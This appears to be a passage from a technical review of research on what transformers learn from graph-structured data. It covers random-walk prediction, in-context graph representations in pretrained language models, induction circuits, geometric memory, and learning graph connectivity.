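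Wang and colleagues propose testing the prediction on a real language model by building a knowledge graph from its training text, computing the graph search entropy and comparing the predicted size with the results of training models of several sizes. They leave this test to future work because it would be expensive.

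## What transformers learn from random-walk sequences

Nobody knows what graph of concepts, if any, lies behind ordinary text, so some researchers build a graph themselves and compare it with what a network learns from it. Most of these experiments train small transformers from scratch, and only those that put the graph in the prompt use large pretrained language models.

### Walks on a circle

*Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (Shi and Cao, 2025) studies a walker on $K$ places arranged in a circle. At each step the walker moves clockwise with probability $p$ and anticlockwise otherwise, and a transformer must predict the next place from the walk so far. The next place depends only on the current one, so the best possible accuracy is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.

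Their transformer has a single layer, which computes

$$f = V\sum_{i} a_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is a list of $K$ numbers with a 1 at the walker's place at step $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The attention weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to 1, and training determines how they depend on the sequence. The value matrix $V$ turns the weighted average into a score for each place.

Shi and Cao proved that, for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 and a long enough walk, gradient descent from all-zero weights reaches the best possible accuracy after a fixed number of training steps. The trained network puts nearly all its attention on the walker's current place, and $V$ becomes proportional to the walk's transition matrix, so the network applies one step of the walk from that place.

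Training starts from a very weak signal. At first all attention weights are equal, so the network can learn only from the average of the whole walk. With six places, 96 observed positions and $p = 1/2$, a place next to the correct answer appears 16.2 times on average, and the place opposite the correct answer 15.6 times. This small difference pushes $V$ towards the transition matrix, which makes the current place more useful than the others. Attention then shifts towards the current place, and $V$ improves further.

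If $p = 1$, the next place is certain, but training fails. With six places, the walker makes exactly 16 laps in 96 steps and visits every place 16 times, so the average is the same whatever the answer. Shi and Cao proved that when the observed walk consists of whole laps, accuracy stays at $1/K$ for every loss function and step size. In their experiments with six places, accuracy was about 50 per cent for $p = 1/2$, which is optimal, and about 17 per cent for $p = 1$, which is no better than guessing.

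The failure comes from starting with all weights at zero, since the same network could represent the solution. Small random starting weights break the tie, but learning was still slow. The random walk took about 400 training steps to learn, and the deterministic walk was still not learned after 1,000. Shi and Cao found the same difficulty in a question-answering task with two possible sentences, "I prefer an apple to an orange" and its reverse. Both sentences contain the same words, so their averages are identical, and accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for the 100 training steps they ran.

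### A graph in the prompt

In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave random walks to trained language models. They mainly used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and repeated the work on a smaller Llama model and two Gemma 2 models. They assigned familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" at random to the nodes of a square grid, a hexagonal grid or a ring. The prompt listed the words that a random walk visited on the grids, or randomly chosen pairs of neighbours on the ring. The models' weights never changed, so they could learn the graph only from the prompt.

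The group averaged the model's internal activity for each word over the last 50 words of the prompt. They then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most (the first two principal components). With enough context, the averages in the deeper layers formed the shape of the graph. One graph was a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides in layer 26.

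The old layout sometimes persisted alongside the new one. When the group arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the first two components still showed the normal order of the week, and the third and fourth showed the scrambled ring. Given enough context, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the scrambled ring.

To measure the fit between activity and graph, the group used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between linked words:

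$$E = \sum_{\text{links }(i,j)} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activity for word $i$. Suppose four words form a chain A–B–C–D, and we place them on a line with their positions centred on zero and the squares adding up to 1. The lowest possible energy is 0.59, at positions 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65, which put the words in order. Swapping B and C raises the energy to 2.

These positions are an eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues above zero vary most smoothly across the graph, and using two of them as coordinates usually gives a good drawing of it. Park and colleagues proved that activity that minimises the energy without collapsing to a point has these eigenvectors as its principal components. In Llama, the similarity between the principal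 components and the eigenvectors was 0.93 to 0.95 for square grids and rings and about 0.75 for hexagonal grids, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### The critical context length

Park and colleagues scored the model by the total probability it gave to valid next words. As the prompt got longer, this score rose slowly at first and then much faster. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast rise. They located the change by fitting two straight lines to each curve, and found that the critical context length grows as a power of the graph's size.

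They suggest percolation as a possible explanation. Each step in the prompt reveals a link. While the revealed links form separate fragments, minimising the energy only sorts the words by fragment. The layout of the graph can appear only once a large connected component exists. They call the analogy "still loose", partly because testing it would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

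A more basic problem is that a random walk never jumps, so the links it reveals always form one connected cluster, and the grid prompts leave no fragments to join. The ring prompts do produce fragments because they list random pairs, but a ring has no useful percolation threshold, since any two missing links split it. For a ring of 50 words, it takes about 175 random pairs on average to leave at most one link missing. Percolation might still describe which links the model has learned, rather than which it has been shown, but nobody has measured that.

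### Copying or using a map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* suggests that the model might predict the next word using a simpler mechanism that doesn't need the graph. An induction circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that came after it. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so copying always gives a valid step. Disabling the parts of the model that do this copying substantially reduced its accuracy.

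Park and colleagues had also considered copying. They calculated how often a word would already have appeared once or twice in the prompt, and this curve did not match the model's improvement on the ring and square grid, which was slow at first and then fast. But this rules out only a perfect copier. On hexagonal grids the model generally did worse than a perfect copier would have, so its accuracy there is not evidence of anything more sophisticated than copying.

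Interventions give better evidence that the layout influences the model's predictions, though it does not fully determine them. Park and colleagues changed the current word's activity along the first two principal components to match another word's. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61 per cent of cases on the ring and 57 per cent on the square grid, compared with 20 and 17 per cent without the change.

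In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two different graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the model's activity contained both layouts at once, in separate directions. When they transplanted activity from the late layers of one run into another, almost all of the first run's preference between the graphs carried over. They conclude that copying works in parallel with inference of the graph's structure.

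A model that has a map of the graph may be unable to use it for anything except continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same layouts in three Gemma 3 models and in OLMo 2. The models reliably predicted valid next words when the walk began their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards, although the layouts were equally good in both cases.

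In a second test, the models had to work out a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", from examples and apply it to a new word. Accuracy peaked at only about 40 per cent, on the 4 × 4 grid. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. State-of-the-art reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, also succeeded only sometimes.

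### Geometric memory

A network can also store a graph in its weights. The obvious way is a lookup table. If $\phi(u)$ is the embedding of node $u$, the list of numbers that represents it, the network's score for $v$ as a neighbour of $u$ is then

$$\phi(u)^\top W \phi(v)$$

where the embeddings can be arbitrary and the matrix $W$ records which pairs are linked. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe a second way, which they call geometric memory. The score is simply $\phi(u)\cdot\phi(v)$, so the embeddings themselves must be arranged so that nearby nodes have similar ones.

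The group tested transformers on a star-shaped graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The task was to name the first step from the centre towards a given end point. The training data contained every link in both directions, along with examples of the task for 75 per cent of the paths. On the remaining paths, the networks reached up to 100 per cent accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. In a star with 5,000 paths, random guessing would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts.

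This task is very hard with a lookup table, because the network would have to chain many look-ups internally to get from the end of a ten-link path to its first node, with no feedback until the last one. When the researchers froze the embeddings, forcing the network to use a lookup table, it failed to learn the task. With trainable embeddings, the first node and the end of each path had similar embeddings, so the network only had to pick the first node most similar to the end point.

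The same layout appeared when the group trained the network on the links alone, without any questions about paths. Nothing in that task requires it, because a lookup table fits the links perfectly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several reasons why a network might still prefer the geometric solution:

| Possible reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The network is too small for a lookup table | The same networks fitted small graphs with frozen embeddings |
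| Training finds the layout sooner | On a small star, the lookup table took 2 steps and the layout about 100 |
| The layout is more compact | For graphs with about as many links as nodes, the lookup table is at most twice as complex |

They partly explain the layout through eigenvectors. If $A$ is the graph's adjacency matrix, the entries of $A^{\ell}$ count the walks of $\ell$ steps between two nodes. Each multiplication by $A$ scales an eigenvector by its eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is 2 and another is 1, ten multiplications scale the first eigenvector by 1,024 and leave the second unchanged. The leading eigenvectors therefore describe how the graph connects over long distances. A network that keeps these and drops the rest has combined many separate links into a map of the whole graph.

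To study this without interference from a lookup table, the group used a simpler network that can score links only by comparing embeddings. Its embeddings converged to a few leading eigenvectors of the Laplacian even with 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain the result. The researchers have only partly proved why this happens. Transformers produced less orderly layouts, which the researchers attribute to competition with the lookup table.

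### When the layout fails to appear

In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) found that memorising a graph often produces no such layout. They trained transformers with up to about 1.7 million weights on several types of graph, mostly with 60 nodes, until the predictions were at least 99.9 per cent valid. They then measured the rank correlation between the distances separating nodes in the graph and the distances separating them in the network's activity. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

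| Graph | Trained on single steps | Trained on eight-step walks |
|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| One-way chain | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Three links per node | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Ring with some links randomly rewired | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to the nodes being interchangeable. If the task treats all nodes alike, many arrangements fit the data equally well, and nothing favours the one that matches the graph. Irregular connections reduce the number of equivalent arrangements.

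The result for the one-way ring is less informative than it looks. Going from node 1 to node 11 takes 10 steps and going back takes 50, but the distance between their activities is the same in both directions, so even a perfect circle of activities would score about zero. The chain does not have this flaw. However, each graph's adjacency matrix has eigenvalues that are all the same size, so there are no leading eigenvectors for a network to favour.

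These points don't remove the conflict, because Reddy and colleagues report the same pattern with two-way links, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found layouts for small rings. One possible reason for the conflict is that some networks learn a zigzag, in which linked nodes are far apart and nodes two steps apart are close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this and trace it to eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. They still count it as geometric memory, but a test based on distances would largely fail to detect it. Applying both groups' tests to the same trained networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

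### Computing connections from powers of a matrix

Another task gives the network the whole graph and requires it to determine which nodes are connected by a path. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies this task because it has an exact method. If $A$ also has 1s on its diagonal, so that a walk can stay where it is, then $A^k$ has a positive entry for every pair of nodes joined by a path of at most $k$ links.

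An attention layer can multiply three copies of its input together, so each layer can triple the distance covered. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve every graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between connected nodes, is at most $3^L$ links, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. With non-negative weights, the model cannot solve all graphs beyond this limit.

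A transformer that can represent the method does not necessarily learn it in training. The group trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, where each pair was linked with probability 0.08. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind. But they failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, although each chain has a diameter of only 9. They also failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate ten-node groups, with every pair inside a group linked. Making the networks deeper did not help.

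The networks had learned a shortcut: they predicted that two nodes were connected if both had many links. This usually works on random graphs because well-linked nodes tend to belong to the same large component, but it fails when a graph has two separate dense groups. Ye and colleagues proved that, under symmetry assumptions, the simplified network's weights split into one part that computes matrix powers and another that applies the shortcut. Both grow early in training. Afterwards, training on unconnected pairs weakens the shortcut because it produces false positives, while training on connected pairs too far apart for the matrix method strengthens it.

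The training graphs had an average of 1.5 links per node, just above the percolation threshold of 1. Shortest paths in random graphs are longest near this threshold, because the large component has just formed and has few loops that shorten routes. Training data near the threshold are therefore especially likely to contain the graphs that lead transformers to learn the shortcut.

Training only on graphs within the network's limit fixed the problem. The simplified network then relied almost entirely on matrix powers, and a standard two-layer transformer generalised to the separate chains. A few graphs over the limit did little harm. Training also failed when the graphs were too small. A one-layer network, which can handle three links, did not learn the general method from graphs with diameters of at most two.

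Ye and colleagues showed this only in networks of one to three layers, on graphs of up to 64 nodes. They cite earlier work in which large language models answered connectivity questions almost perfectly on small graphs, but that accuracy does not show whether the models compute matrix powers or use a shortcut.
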